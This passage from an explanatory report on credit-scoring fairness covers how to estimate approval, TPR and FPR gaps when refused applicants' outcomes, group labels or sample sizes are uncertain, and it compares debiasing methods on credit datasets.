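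Kozodoi and colleagues found that reject inference improved scores only modestly when used to train them, but was much more useful for evaluating them. Their evaluation method repeatedly assigns random outcomes to rejected applicants according to their estimated risk, then averages the results. It reduced the typical error in estimating a score's area under the curve from 0.123 to 0.011. They didn't compare groups, so the result doesn't show that the method could estimate a TPR gap as accurately.

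### Reporting a range

An analyst can also leave the missing outcomes unknown and calculate the range of results they allow. Without assumptions about those outcomes, the range is usually too wide to be useful. In the running example, the base-rate gap could be anywhere from 0.32 in Group A's favour to 0.12 in Group B's, so the lender can't tell from its own records which group repays more often.

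A fairly weak assumption can narrow the range a lot. Suppose the lender has good reason to think that between 30% and 60% of the people it refused in each group would have defaulted. The base-rate gap must then be between 0.03 and 0.16, and the TPR gap between 0.04 and 0.17, both in Group A's favour. An auditor could conclude that the lender refuses Group B's repayers more often than Group A's. The FPR could still be higher in either group.

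Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) developed this approach in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. They assume a limit on how much more likely unfunded applicants are to default than funded applicants with the same recorded details, then relax the limit to see how the results change. They tested the approach on 372,346 applications to Commonwealth Bank. The bank had funded about a third of these, and the rest included applicants who turned down its offer.

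A score trained on the funded loans had a mean squared error of 0.169 for applicants with incomes below the median and 0.136 for those above it. The two groups' ranges of possible error began to overlap only when unfunded applicants were allowed to be up to 1.69 times as likely to default as similar funded ones. If the true ratio is lower, the score was less accurate for poorer applicants by this measure. But both errors are puzzlingly large, since only 2% of funded loans defaulted within the five months studied. Predicting zero risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 on a representative sample of those loans. The area under the curve, another measure of the score's performance, was almost the same for both income groups to begin with.

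Some conclusions don't depend on the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the error rate and fairness by the approval gap. They test whether any pattern of missing outcomes would put a lender's classifier on the best possible trade-off between the two. If none would, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups, with no larger approval gap, whether or not the refused applicants would have repaid. This could help in the search for a less discriminatory alternative, although the method has yet to be applied to real loans.

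### Six measures of the American mortgage market

*Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, shows how much the treatment of refused applicants matters. The researchers used 211.8 million mortgage applications from 2004 to 2023 and linked 39.3 million approved loans to payment records. Among these loans, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers defaulted, meaning they fell at least 90 days behind within two years.

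They calculated six measures, which cover different people.

| Measure | Who it covers | Black applicants compared with white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | All applicants | Refused more often |
| Conditional demographic parity | All applicants, compared with similar ones | Refused more often, by an amount that varied more than sixfold with the method |
| Default rate | Borrowers | 2 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the year |
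| Marginal outcome test | Borrowers whom one lender approved and another refused | Defaulted more often |
| Equalised odds | Borrowers who had applied more than once | Non-defaulters were less likely to have every application approved, while defaulters were about equally likely |
| Representativeness | All applicants, ranked by predicted risk | Slightly over-represented among those approved |

The fourth and fifth measures use refused applications for which repayment outcomes are known. If someone sends nearly identical applications to two lenders and only one lends, the records show both the refusal and how the person repaid. The data don't identify applicants, so the researchers matched applications with an algorithm, and they estimate that more than 92% of the matches are correct.

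Among people who repaid, Black applicants were six percentage points less likely than white applicants to have all their applications approved. This supports the concern behind equalised odds, that creditworthy people in one group find it harder to borrow. But the measure leaves out people whom every lender refused, who have the most reason to complain. It also counts anyone with at least one refusal, so a group whose members apply to more lenders would look worse even if each application had the same chance of approval.

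The marginal outcome test suggests the opposite. Applicants with one approval and one refusal are presumably near the cutoff, and if lenders had held Black applicants to a stricter standard, those who got loans should have defaulted less often. They defaulted more often. This supports the view that a single cutoff can produce large gaps without a stricter standard for anyone. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lenders' models may underestimate Black applicants' risk, or that lenders may consider factors other than default. Representativeness gives a similar result, but it depends on extrapolation because it ranks refused applicants with a model trained on borrowers. The researchers don't conclude whether lenders' decisions were unfair.

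### Defaults caused by the economy or the loan

In the same mortgage data, the gap in default rates widened substantially in the financial crisis of 2007–08 and again in the 2020 pandemic. This is some evidence that recorded repayment partly measures who is exposed to bad times. It isn't proof, because the gap in percentage points also widens when default rates rise in the same proportion in both groups. Lenders' standards and the mix of borrowers also changed over those years.

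*How Costly is Noise?* also found that, among people with no past defaults on their credit reports, minority and low-income applicants were more likely to default for the first time. The study cites earlier research showing that these groups' earnings fall more in recessions, and suggests that these shocks make default harder to predict. It calls this evidence suggestive. The finding fits the argument from unequal wealth, but these defaults still cost lenders money, so a supporter of the single cutoff would want scores to reflect them.

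There is less evidence here that loan terms cause the gap. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026), a study of LendingClub loans, reports a median interest rate of 15.31% for defaulters earning under $50,000 a year and 14.49% for those earning over $100,000. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the difference is about $4 a month, too little to explain many defaults. Larger differences might matter more, but to find out, researchers would have to compare similar borrowers who paid different rates for reasons unrelated to their risk.

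### Thin credit files

A thin credit file, one that covers few accounts or only a short time, gives a lender little information even if everything in it is correct. *How Costly is Noise?* reports that the area under the curve of a widely used score was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as other consumers to have only one or two accounts. Minority applicants were also about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which made their future repayment harder to predict.

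Differences in the amount of credit history on file, past defaults and types of loan accounted for 46–53% of the gap between groups in the score's accuracy. In models that the researchers trained on 364,979 mortgage applicants, fitting each group separately or giving the smaller group more weight barely changed the gap.

Thin files are a fault in the classifier's inputs and don't make the repayment record wrong. They wouldn't affect a perfect classifier, but they do affect real ones, and the record can then reinforce the problem because a person who can't get a loan can't build up a history of repaying one. In the researchers' model of mortgage lending, making scores equally precise for all groups shrank differences in approval rates by about half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people who had been refused even though lending to them would have been efficient.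 This supports Hardt and colleagues' argument that lenders should invest in better information about groups they predict badly. But the rest of the approval gap remained, so better information alone wouldn't produce demographic parity.

### Errors in the repayment label

A label error is a mistake in the record, such as a repaid loan that a lender reports as a default. Suppose lenders wrongly recorded 40 of Group B's 800 repayers as defaulters. The recorded base-rate gap would be 0.14 instead of 0.10. A classifier that matched the record perfectly would refuse those 40 people, yet its equalised odds difference, measured against the record, would be zero. Its true TPR would be 0.95 in Group B and 1 in Group A. The approval gap of 0.14 would be the only sign of the errors, and an auditor couldn't tell how much of it they caused.

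*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a similar case in lending, with labels that become less and less accurate for one group. The model stayed calibrated against the faulty labels but not against the true ones. Most methods of adjusting its decisions afterwards failed to meet any of the group fairness criteria. Enforcing demographic parity was the exception, and leaving the protected attribute out of the model also helped. These results favour demographic parity when labels are wrong in this way, but a simulation can't show how often real labels have this error.

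There is little evidence of such errors in credit data. *How Costly is Noise?* considers whether defaults go unrecorded more often in some groups, because payday lenders and others don't report to the main credit bureaus. Adding data on payday loans to the models didn't reduce the differences in accuracy between groups. That makes payday loans an unlikely explanation, though other kinds of unreported debt might still matter.

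Boddupalli's study shows how an analyst could introduce errors while trying to remove them. Some data-cleaning methods flag a record as a probable mistake when a model confidently predicts a different outcome. Boddupalli applied this idea to 1,344,936 finished LendingClub loans, flagging defaulters whose predicted chance of default was below 15%. This flagged 2.40% of defaulters earning over $100,000, but only 0.38% of those earning under $50,000. LendingClub had written off these loans, and nothing suggests that the labels were wrong. Deleting the flagged loans would remove 1,057 of the 44,069 defaults by high earners, making that group look slightly safer than it was.

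The study found a much larger difference in how well a fuller model identified defaulters, catching 73% of those with low incomes and 56% of those with high incomes. With repayment coded as 1, the false positive rates are 0.27 and 0.44, so the model was more likely to misclassify high-income defaulters as good risks. Removing income from the model cut the gap from 16.9 percentage points to 7.5, and removing the interest rate as well cut it to 3.6.

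The gap that Boddupalli treats as a serious failure hidden by good calibration may simply reflect different default rates between income groups. If high earners default less often, a calibrated score with a single cutoff will usually miss a larger share of their defaulters, for the reasons Corbett-Davies and colleagues give. The data also contain only loans LendingClub made, so they can't show how well the model would identify defaulters among all applicants.

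### Lending at random to find out

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls a comparison on a sample of both accepted and rejected applicants, with their actual outcomes, the "acid test" of reject inference. It explains that few lenders have such a sample because they would have to lend to people they would normally refuse. If the lender in the running example approved 50 randomly chosen people it had refused in each group, about 42 of these 100 would default and 58 would repay. At the earlier cost ratio, the lender would lose about as much as it earns on 136 repaid loans.

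Lending just below the cutoff is cheaper and can still be informative. In the running example, 112 people in Group A and 192 in Group B fall between the present cutoff and the lowest cutoff considered earlier. By approving a random sample of them, the lender could learn that about 64% of that band would repay in Group A and 58% in Group B. It could then work out that, apart from sampling error, the TPR gap was between 0.03 and 0.17 in Group A's favour, even with no information about the people below the band.

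Researchers can sometimes approximate this experiment with existing data. American regulators examine how well banks serve their local communities, and banks tend to lend more freely just before an examination. *How Costly is Noise?* uses this looser lending to study borrowers whom banks would otherwise have narrowly refused. The comparison works only if people who apply just before an examination are otherwise like those who apply at other times.

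The results could change what each side should argue. If refused applicants in Group B repaid more often than those in Group A with the same score, the score would be underestimating Group B's likelihood of repaying, and a supporter of any of the three views could favour approving more Group B applicants. If the refused Group B applicants repaid less often, as the mortgage evidence on marginal borrowers suggests they might, correcting the score would widen the approval gap. If they repaid equally often, the dispute would turn to why fewer people in Group B have high scores.

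Random approvals on the usual terms couldn't answer that last question, but a lender could learn more by also varying the interest rate at random among the people it approves. If the groups' repayment rates moved much closer together at a lower interest rate, loan pricing would be causing part of the recorded gap. If they didn't, unequal savings and income shocks would be likelier causes, and bank-account records from before and after each default could help distinguish them.

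## Sampling error and missing group data

Even if a lender knows every applicant's outcome, its measured gaps depend partly on who happened to apply. The approval gap among the 2,000 people in the running example is exactly 0.14. But auditors usually want to know how a classifier will treat future applicants, which makes those 2,000 people a sample, and a gap measured on a small sample can be far from the true one. A lender that doesn't record race also has to guess who belongs to each group.

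### The standard error of a gap

A standard error is the typical distance between a figure from a sample and the true figure. For the difference between two groups' rates, it is

√[ r_A(1 − r_A) / n_A + r_B(1 − r_B) / n_B ],

where r is a group's rate and n is the number of people the rate covers. That means all of a group's applicants for the approval rate, but only its repayers for the TPR and only its defaulters for the FPR. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured gap gives a 95% confidence interval, which contains the true gap in about 95% of samples.

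| Gap, A minus B | People counted, A and B | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate: 0.14 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| TPR: 0.10 | 900 and 800 | 0.017 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| FPR: 0.05 | 100 and 200 | 0.059 | −0.07 to 0.17 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the approval and TPR gaps, but it could easily explain the FPR gap. An auditor can't tell from these records which group's defaulters are more likely to get a loan. Narrowing the interval around the FPR gap to plus or minus 0.05 would require about 720 defaulters from each group, which means about 7,200 applicants from Group A.

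Comparing the approval gap with a perfect classifier's takes more care, because the perfect classifier's gap equals the base-rate gap of 0.10, which is also an estimate from the same applicants. The auditor can score each approved defaulter 1, each refused repayer −1 and each correct decision 0. A group's average score is its approval rate minus its base rate, which is −0.05 in Group A and −0.09 in Group B. The approval gap therefore exceeds the perfect classifier's by 0.04. The standard error of this excess is 0.019, so the interval runs from 0.003 to 0.077 and just excludes zero. An auditor who treated the two gaps as coming from separate samples would get a standard error of 0.024 and conclude that chance could explain the excess.

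The formula is unreliable when a rate is 0 or 1. In Fairlearn's 18-record example, one group's FPR of 1 is based on two people and another's FPR of 0 on one person, yet the formula gives the gap a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for extreme rates, is 0.34 to 1 for the first FPR and 0 to 0.79 for the second.

### A bootstrap recipe

The bootstrap estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the existing one. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, describe the "percentile" version, which works like this for two groups:

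```
repeat 2,000 times:
    for each group:
        draw as many people as the group has, with replacement
    calculate the approval, TPR and FPR gaps, A minus B

sort the 2,000 values of each gap
95% interval = the 50th value to the 1,950th
```

"With replacement" means one person can appear several times in a draw and another not at all. Each draw keeps a person's decision and outcome together, so the same method also works for the excess over the perfect classifier's gap. The analyst should keep each gap's sign until the end, because an absolute gap can't fall below zero and its interval will almost always exclude zero, even if the classifier treats both groups alike.

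The procedure treats the classifier as fixed. A lender that plans to retrain its model would also have to refit it on fresh draws of the training data to see how much the gaps might change.

### A test set with 76 young borrowers

German Credit, one of the most widely used datasets in fairness research, has only 1,000 records. According to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), 190 of the borrowers are aged 25 or under. If a researcher sets aside 40% of the records for testing, the test set will include about 76 of them.

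Of the young borrowers, 42.1% are bad risks, compared with 27.2% of the older ones, so the test set would contain about 32 young defaulters and 88 older ones. An FPR of 0.4 among the young defaulters would have a standard error of 0.087. Using the overall bad-risk rate of 30% instead would give only 23 young defaulters and a standard error of 0.10. With the group-specific rates, the standard error of the FPR gap between the age groups is also 0.10, so a researcher would have to find a gap of about 0.20 before ruling out chance.

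A perfect classifier would have an approval gap of 0.149 between the age groups across all 1,000 records. In a test set of 400, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about 0.03 to 0.27, so even this benchmark is very uncertain.

The data also contain a far higher share of defaulters than the bank's actual lending did. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release of the data, describes bad credits as "heavily oversampled". If only 5% of the bank's borrowers had defaulted, the same records would imply a base-rate gap of about 0.04 instead of 0.149. Oversampling doesn't distort TPRs and FPRs in this way, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Anyone using German Credit to study demographic parity should therefore reweight the records first, if they can find the bank's true default rate.

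### Why measured gaps come out too large

Researchers usually report a gap without its sign, which makes it too large on average. Suppose a classifier treats two groups identically. The signed gap will be positive in some samples and negative in others, and will average zero, but its absolute value can't be negative. If the signed gap follows a bell curve with a standard error of s, the average absolute gap is

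s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8s.

In the German Credit test set, that comes to an FPR gap of 0.08 between age groups that the classifier treats alike.

The equalised odds difference is the larger of two gaps, which increases the bias. The TPR and FPR gaps come from different people, so their sampling errors are independent. If both true gaps are zero, the larger measured gap averages

√(2/π) × √(s² for TPR + s² for FPR).

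Suppose a classifier approves 85% of repayers and 40% of defaulters at every age. In the German Credit test set, the gap in approval rates between young and older people then has a standard error of 0.059 for repayers and 0.101 for defaulters, and sampling error alone produces an average equalised odds difference of 0.09. A reported difference of that size is therefore not evidence that the classifier treats the two age groups differently.

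The problem gets much worse when the gap is measured as the highest rate minus the lowest across many groups. The table shows what happens if a lender divides 2,000 applicants into groups of equal size and every applicant has the same 78% chance of approval.

| Number of groups | People in each | Average demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.09 |
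| 40 | 50 | 0.25 |

A lender that checked 40 combinations of sex, age and ethnicity could report a gap of 0.25 even if there were no true difference between them. Sampling error inflates the gap less when the true gap is large. With two groups and a true gap of two standard errors, the measured absolute gap is less than 1% too large on average.

Lum and colleagues simulated six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the highest rate minus the lowest, and found that all six were biased upwards. They corrected the variance of the groups' rates because its bias has a simple formula. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so an analyst can subtract the second part. With two groups, the correction becomes

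corrected gap² = measured gap² − standard error²,

with any negative result set to zero. In the running example, it barely changes the TPR gap, from 0.10 to 0.098, but reduces the FPR gap from 0.05 to zero.

Bootstrapping this corrected figure brings the bias back, because each new draw adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract nearly twice as much from each draw. In their simulation of 100 groups of 50 people with identical true rates, the 95% intervals from the doubly corrected version contained the true variance of zero 99.7% of the time, while those from the uncorrected and singly corrected versions never did.

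On the Adult census data, the usual intervals indicated that a model's TPR differed by race and by age, but the doubly corrected intervals included zero in both cases. The TPRs may still have differed. Some groups were tiny (American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test records), so the data may have been too sparse to reveal a difference.

### A statistical test for credit models

Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, replace fixed limits such as the four-fifths rule with a significance test. Their null hypothesis is that a model exactly satisfies a chosen criterion, such as demographic parity or equalised odds.

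The test compares the observed counts of approvals and refusals with the counts expected if both groups had the same rate:

test statistic = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected.

For demographic parity, the sum covers the approved and refused applicants in each group. In the running example, the expected counts are 780 approvals and 220 refusals per group, and the statistic is 57.1. If parity held, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the test rejects demographic parity. For equalised odds, the analyst does the same calculation separately for repayers and defaulters and adds the results. Repayers contribute 33.8 and defaulters 0.7, for a total of 34.5, which is above the threshold of 5.99.

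Hurlin and colleagues applied the test to six kinds of model trained on German Credit. When gender was an input, the test rejected demographic parity for all six. Without gender, it rejected parity only for a neural network, with a p-value of 0.007. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if the null hypothesis is true. The neural network result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers ran 36 tests on the models without gender. Two of them rejected at the 5% level, about as many as would by chance if every model were fair.

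They also found that small changes to a decision tree's training settings could reverse the result of the parity test. One tree passed with a p-value of 0.53, while another with slightly different settings failed with 0.02. They then tried 891 combinations of settings and found 33 trees that failed the test and had an area under the curve between 0.83 and 0.92. They present this as a risk for lenders, since a routine technical choice could make a model unfair. But 33 is 3.7% of 891, no more than chance might produce, although the accuracy requirement may have excluded other trees that failed.

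To find which inputs cause a failure, the researchers give every applicant the same value for one input, leave the model unchanged and rerun the test. If any value raises the p-value above 5%, they call that input a candidate variable. They found six for the tree that failed: the loan's duration and purpose, and the applicant's credit history, savings, account status and telephone. Treating everyone as having no telephone raised the p-value to 0.52 and lowered the area under the curve only from 0.839 to 0.833.

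A model can also pass this test by approving nearly everyone, because that leaves almost no gap between groups. Setting everyone's loan duration to eight months gave a p-value of 0.58, but the error figures that Hurlin and colleagues report imply that the tree then approved about 98% of repayers and 91% of defaulters. The result therefore doesn't show that loan duration was acting as a substitute for gender.

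The German Credit results are also weaker because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 1,000 records. With the Taiwanese card data, they tested the models on 8,575 customers whose records were not used for training. The test rejected demographic parity for two models and equal opportunity for one of them. With a sample this large, even a small gap can fail the test. The p-value of 0.02 for one model implies an approval gap of only about 1.5 to 2 percentage points, assuming the model approved 80% to 90% of the customers tested and 60% of those customers were women, as in the full data. A lender or regulator needs the gap's size and interval, as well as the p-value, to decide whether the gap matters.

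### The sex variable in German Credit

Hurlin and colleagues describe the German Credit borrowers as 310 women and 690 men, but nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from the data. The dataset combines sex and marital status in one variable. The original documentation listed each code as covering only men or only women, but according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's corrected release, code 2 covers women who are or have been married as well as single men. The 310 "women" are the people with that code, so an unknown number of them are single men. A gap between these two groups therefore can't show how a model treats women.

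The correction appeared in November 2019, but researchers kept using the variable. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* split it into sex and marital status in 2021. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) finds that many group fairness studies have used the variable, some of them years after the correction, and describes such experiments as "noisy at best".

Other codes are wrong too. The original documentation reverses the one for foreign workers, which implies that fewer than 5% of the German bank's borrowers were German. These mistakes don't change a model's predictions, but they can mislead anyone trying to explain the predictions or identify the loan purposes or kinds of credit history behind a gap. Age doesn't have this problem, so it is safer for comparing groups in these data, despite the small number of young borrowers.

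### Inferring race from surname and address

Many lenders don't know their applicants' race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American credit card and car-loan companies at the time had to show that they didn't discriminate by race, but could not require applicants to state it. Regulators used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate each person's race from their surname and address, using census data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a case that ended in a $98 million penalty for a large car-loan company.

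BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, so it can multiply how much each one changes the odds. Suppose two groups are equal in size, an applicant's surname is three times as common in Group B as in Group A, and people in Group B are twice as likely as people in Group A to live in the applicant's area. The odds that the applicant belongs to Group B are then 3 × 2 = 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%.

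An analyst can assign people to a group if their probability of belonging to it passes a threshold, and leave out everyone else. Chen and colleagues propose weighting people by probability instead, so this applicant would count as 0.86 of a person in Group B and 0.14 of a person in Group A. They compare the methods using an invented town with 100 people from each group. The richer neighbourhood has 70 people from Group A and 30 from Group B, and the poorer one has 30 from Group A and 70 from Group B. The analyst knows only where people live, so a threshold of one half assigns everyone in the richer neighbourhood to Group A. The first two policies in this table come from Chen and colleagues, and the last is a variation with the opposite preference.

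| Lending policy | True approval gap | Gap with a threshold | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Richer: approve 70% of A and 80% of B. Poorer: 20% of A and 30% of B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Richer: approve 80% of A and 70% of B. Poorer: 30% of A and 20% of B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The threshold exaggerates the gap in all three cases because it treats differences between neighbourhoods as differences between groups. Weighting is accurate if neighbours have the same chance of approval regardless of group. It overstates the gap if the lender favours Group B within each neighbourhood and understates it if the lender favours Group A, the case an auditor would most want to catch.

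Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included applicants' own reports of their race. They inferred race from location alone because the public data had no surnames. The threshold method overstated the approval gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Weighting understated them, because most applicants lived in areas where lenders approved white people more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased both the overstatement and the share of people left out, which went from 6.5% to 63%. Sampling error is negligible with 17 million applications, so collecting more wouldn't have fixed either method.

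*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) is more positive about methods that also use names, describing them as quite accurate across whole populations, which keeps the bias relatively low. But the bias can be substantial if the average probabilities differ much from the groups' true shares, so the paper suggests recalculating the gap under several assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are.

### How wrong group labels affect each gap

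Random mistakes in group membership usually shrink a gap because they mix the groups together. If an analyst assigned a random 10% of each group in the running example to the other group, the approval gap would fall from 0.14 to 0.11, the TPR gap from 0.10 to 0.08 and the FPR gap from 0.05 to 0.04. A perfect classifier's approval gap would fall from 0.10 to 0.08. Its equalised odds difference would stay at zero however many people were misassigned, because the classifier approves every repayer and refuses every defaulter.

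For other classifiers, the group predictor's mistakes can change the TPR and FPR gaps in either direction if they are related to the lender's decisions. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022), in *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, calculate how large the true gaps could be. Their method doesn't need records that contain both group membership and repayment, because an analyst can measure the group predictor's errors on one dataset and the classifier's apparent TPRs and FPRs on another.

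Suppose the groups in the running example are inferred, and 20 of the 1,000 people in each really belong to the other. The TPR gap would be largest if the 20 people wrongly placed in Group A were all repayers whom the lender refused, and the 20 wrongly placed in Group B were all repayers whom it approved. After correcting these mistakes, the TPRs would be 830/900 = 0.92 and 620/800 = 0.78, a gap of 0.147. In general, if the same number of people are in the wrong group on each side,

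largest TPR gap = measured gap + u × (1/r_A + 1/r_B),

where u is the share of all applicants wrongly placed in each group (0.01 here), and r_A and r_B are the shares of all applicants who are repayers in each inferred group (0.45 and 0.40). The formula for the FPR gap uses defaulters instead. Their shares are only 0.05 and 0.10, so the true FPR gap could be as large as 0.35, seven times the measured one. Errors in 2% of group labels are therefore a modest problem for the TPR gap and a severe one for the FPR gap.

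These are worst cases, and a real predictor's mistakes are unlikely to correlate so strongly with a lender's decisions. The bounds hold only if the predictor is accurate enough for the data, which an analyst can check with the figures already available.

Bharti and colleagues also show that equalising TPRs across inferred groups minimises the worst possible gap between the true groups if the group predictor makes equal numbers of mistakes in both directions, but may not otherwise. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 people placed in Group B really belong to Group A, and nobody placed in Group A belongs to Group B. If the lender approved 85% of repayers in both inferred groups, the true TPR gap could be as large as 0.08. If it approved 85% in inferred Group A and 82% in inferred Group B, the worst case would fall to 0.05, even though the measured gap would rise from zero to 0.03.

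## What comparisons of debiasing methods show

To narrow a gap, a lender can change its training data, how it trains the model, or the decisions it makes with the model's scores. Kozodoi and colleagues catalogue 22 debiasing methods of these three kinds. Researchers rank these methods by how much they reduce a gap and how much accuracy or profit they lose. Many of the rankings depend on choices that have little to do with the methods, such as each model's cutoff.

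### Changing the training data

Reweighing makes some past borrowers count for more than others in training. The weight for a borrower in group a with outcome y is

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The top line is the share of records that would have this combination if repayment were unrelated to group, and the bottom line is the actual share. In the running example, 85% of all 2,000 applicants repay, so each group would then have 850 repayers and 150 defaulters. The weights are 850/900 = 0.94 for Group A's repayers, 150/100 = 1.50 for its defaulters, 850/800 = 1.06 for Group B's repayers and 150/200 = 0.75 for its defaulters. Both groups then have a weighted base rate of 0.85, which is why reweighing targets demographic parity. (Kozodoi and colleagues' own worked example gives 0.18/0.12 as 0.9. It should be 1.5.)

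Reweighing changes predictions only where the model is unsure, so it can't remove a perfect classifier's approval gap. When an imperfect model can use group membership, the weights multiply its predicted odds of repayment by 0.94/1.50 = 0.63 in Group A and 1.06/0.75 = 1.42 in Group B. A lender that requires a score of 82% after reweighing is then requiring an 88% chance of repayment in Group A and 76% in Group B. If the model can't use group membership, the weights work only through inputs related to it, and their effect is harder to predict.

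The disparate impact remover changes the inputs instead. It gives people at the 30th percentile of income in Group A and Group B the same adjusted income, and does the same at every other percentile and for other inputs. People keep their rank within their own group, but the adjusted inputs no longer reveal their group. This also targets demographic parity. The lender has to know each new applicant's group to make the adjustment, which is a legal problem if the groups are defined by race or sex. A related method, learning fair representations, replaces the inputs with an encoding that hides group membership.

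### Changing how the model learns

A lender can add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + η × penalty,

where η sets how much extra error the lender will accept to reduce the penalty. In the prejudice remover, the penalty is the mutual information between the prediction ŷ and the group a,

Σ P(ŷ, a) ln [P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ) × P(a))],

summed over every combination of prediction and group. It is zero when approval rates are equal, so it targets demographic parity. For the decisions in the running example it is 0.014.

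A constraint limits the gap between groups, whereas a penalty allows any gap but counts it against the model. The meta fair algorithm requires the lower group's rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the higher group's, and a lender can apply this requirement to approval rates, error rates or precision. AdaFair, one of the methods that Giang and colleagues tested, trains a series of simple models and reweights each record along the way, based on how much the combined model's error rates have differed between groups so far.

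Adversarial debiasing trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's group, as in Zhao and Gordon's experiment. In the version Kozodoi and colleagues tested, the adversary receives both the classifier's prediction and the true outcome. Because the outcome is already an input, the classifier's prediction helps the adversary only if predictions differ between the groups among people who repaid or among people who defaulted. The method therefore targets equalised odds, and a perfect classifier would incur no penalty.

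### Changing decisions after training

Reject option classification changes decisions about people whose scores are close to the cutoff. Within a chosen band, the lender approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else. This is the same as setting the disadvantaged group's cutoff at the bottom of the band and everyone else's at the top. A band that is too wide can reverse the gap. If it stretched from the lowest to the highest of the three cutoffs considered earlier, the lender would approve 55% of Group A and 90% of Group B, replacing a gap of 0.14 with one of 0.35 in Group B's favour.

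Separate cutoffs also have a theoretical justification. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) shows that the most accurate classifier under a limit on the approval gap, the TPR gap or the FPR gap uses a separate cutoff for each group. It also proves that the trade-off curve is convex, so each further equal reduction in the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

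Hardt and colleagues devised a correction that changes some decisions at random to achieve equalised odds. Platt scaling by group targets calibration instead, by fitting a separate curve in each group to convert scores into repayment rates.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose a simpler method for models that use the protected attribute as an input. The lender scores each applicant twice, once as a member of each group, and takes the average:

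new score = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)].

This removes the direct effect of group membership but not what the other inputs reveal about it. Arévalo and Oliva state a theorem that the equalised odds difference then can't exceed half the average change in score when the group is switched. The theorem can't be right, because switching the group changes nothing in a model that ignores group membership, so every such model would have to satisfy equalised odds. The classifier in the running example could make its decisions without using group membership, yet its equalised odds difference is 0.10.

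### Eight methods on seven credit datasets

Kozodoi and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons on credit data. They used seven datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 records and compared applicants under 25 with older ones. They held back 40% of each dataset for testing and trained on five different portions of the rest. They combined the methods that change data or decisions with logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. The table shows the average change from a scorecard with no debiasing. "Signed average" is their measure of equalised odds, the absolute value of half the sum of the TPR and FPR gaps.

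| Method | Target | Approval gap | Signed average | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Demographic parity | −66% | −61% | −23% |
| Disparate impact remover | Demographic parity | −5% | −5% | −11% |
| Prejudice remover | Demographic parity | −12% | −9% | −4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Equalised odds | −9% | −3% | −14% |
| Meta fair algorithm | Several possible | +7% | +21% | −7% |
| Reject option classification | Either gap | −75% | −75% | −31% |
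| Equalised odds correction | Equalised odds | −26% | +11% | −60% |
| Platt scaling by group | Calibration | +85% | +108% | −27% |

They conclude that a lender's best choices are the prejudice remover, which costs little, and reject option classification, which is easier to add to an existing scorecard and narrows the gaps far more. Among the best combinations of profit and fairness that any method reached, getting the signed average below 0.2 cost about 5% of profit, while getting it to zero cost more than 35%. This steep rise fits Zeng and colleagues' theorem, but the figures are probably optimistic because the researchers selected and evaluated these combinations on the same test records.

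Tuning accounts for much of the contrast between the two recommended methods. Kozodoi and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise profit. Unlike reweighing, the prejudice remover has a setting, η, that controls the trade-off between fairness and profit. A higher η might have narrowed the gap much more, but also reduced profit much more.

The prejudice remover's 4% loss is also hard to reconcile with its results on individual datasets, since it earned more than the ordinary scorecard on five of the seven. On the Taiwanese card data it made 0.088 per euro lent, against the ordinary scorecard's 0.064. The likely reason is that the ordinary figure averages four kinds of model, some of them weak, while the prejudice remover is a single, separate model. Part of the difference is therefore unrelated to debiasing.

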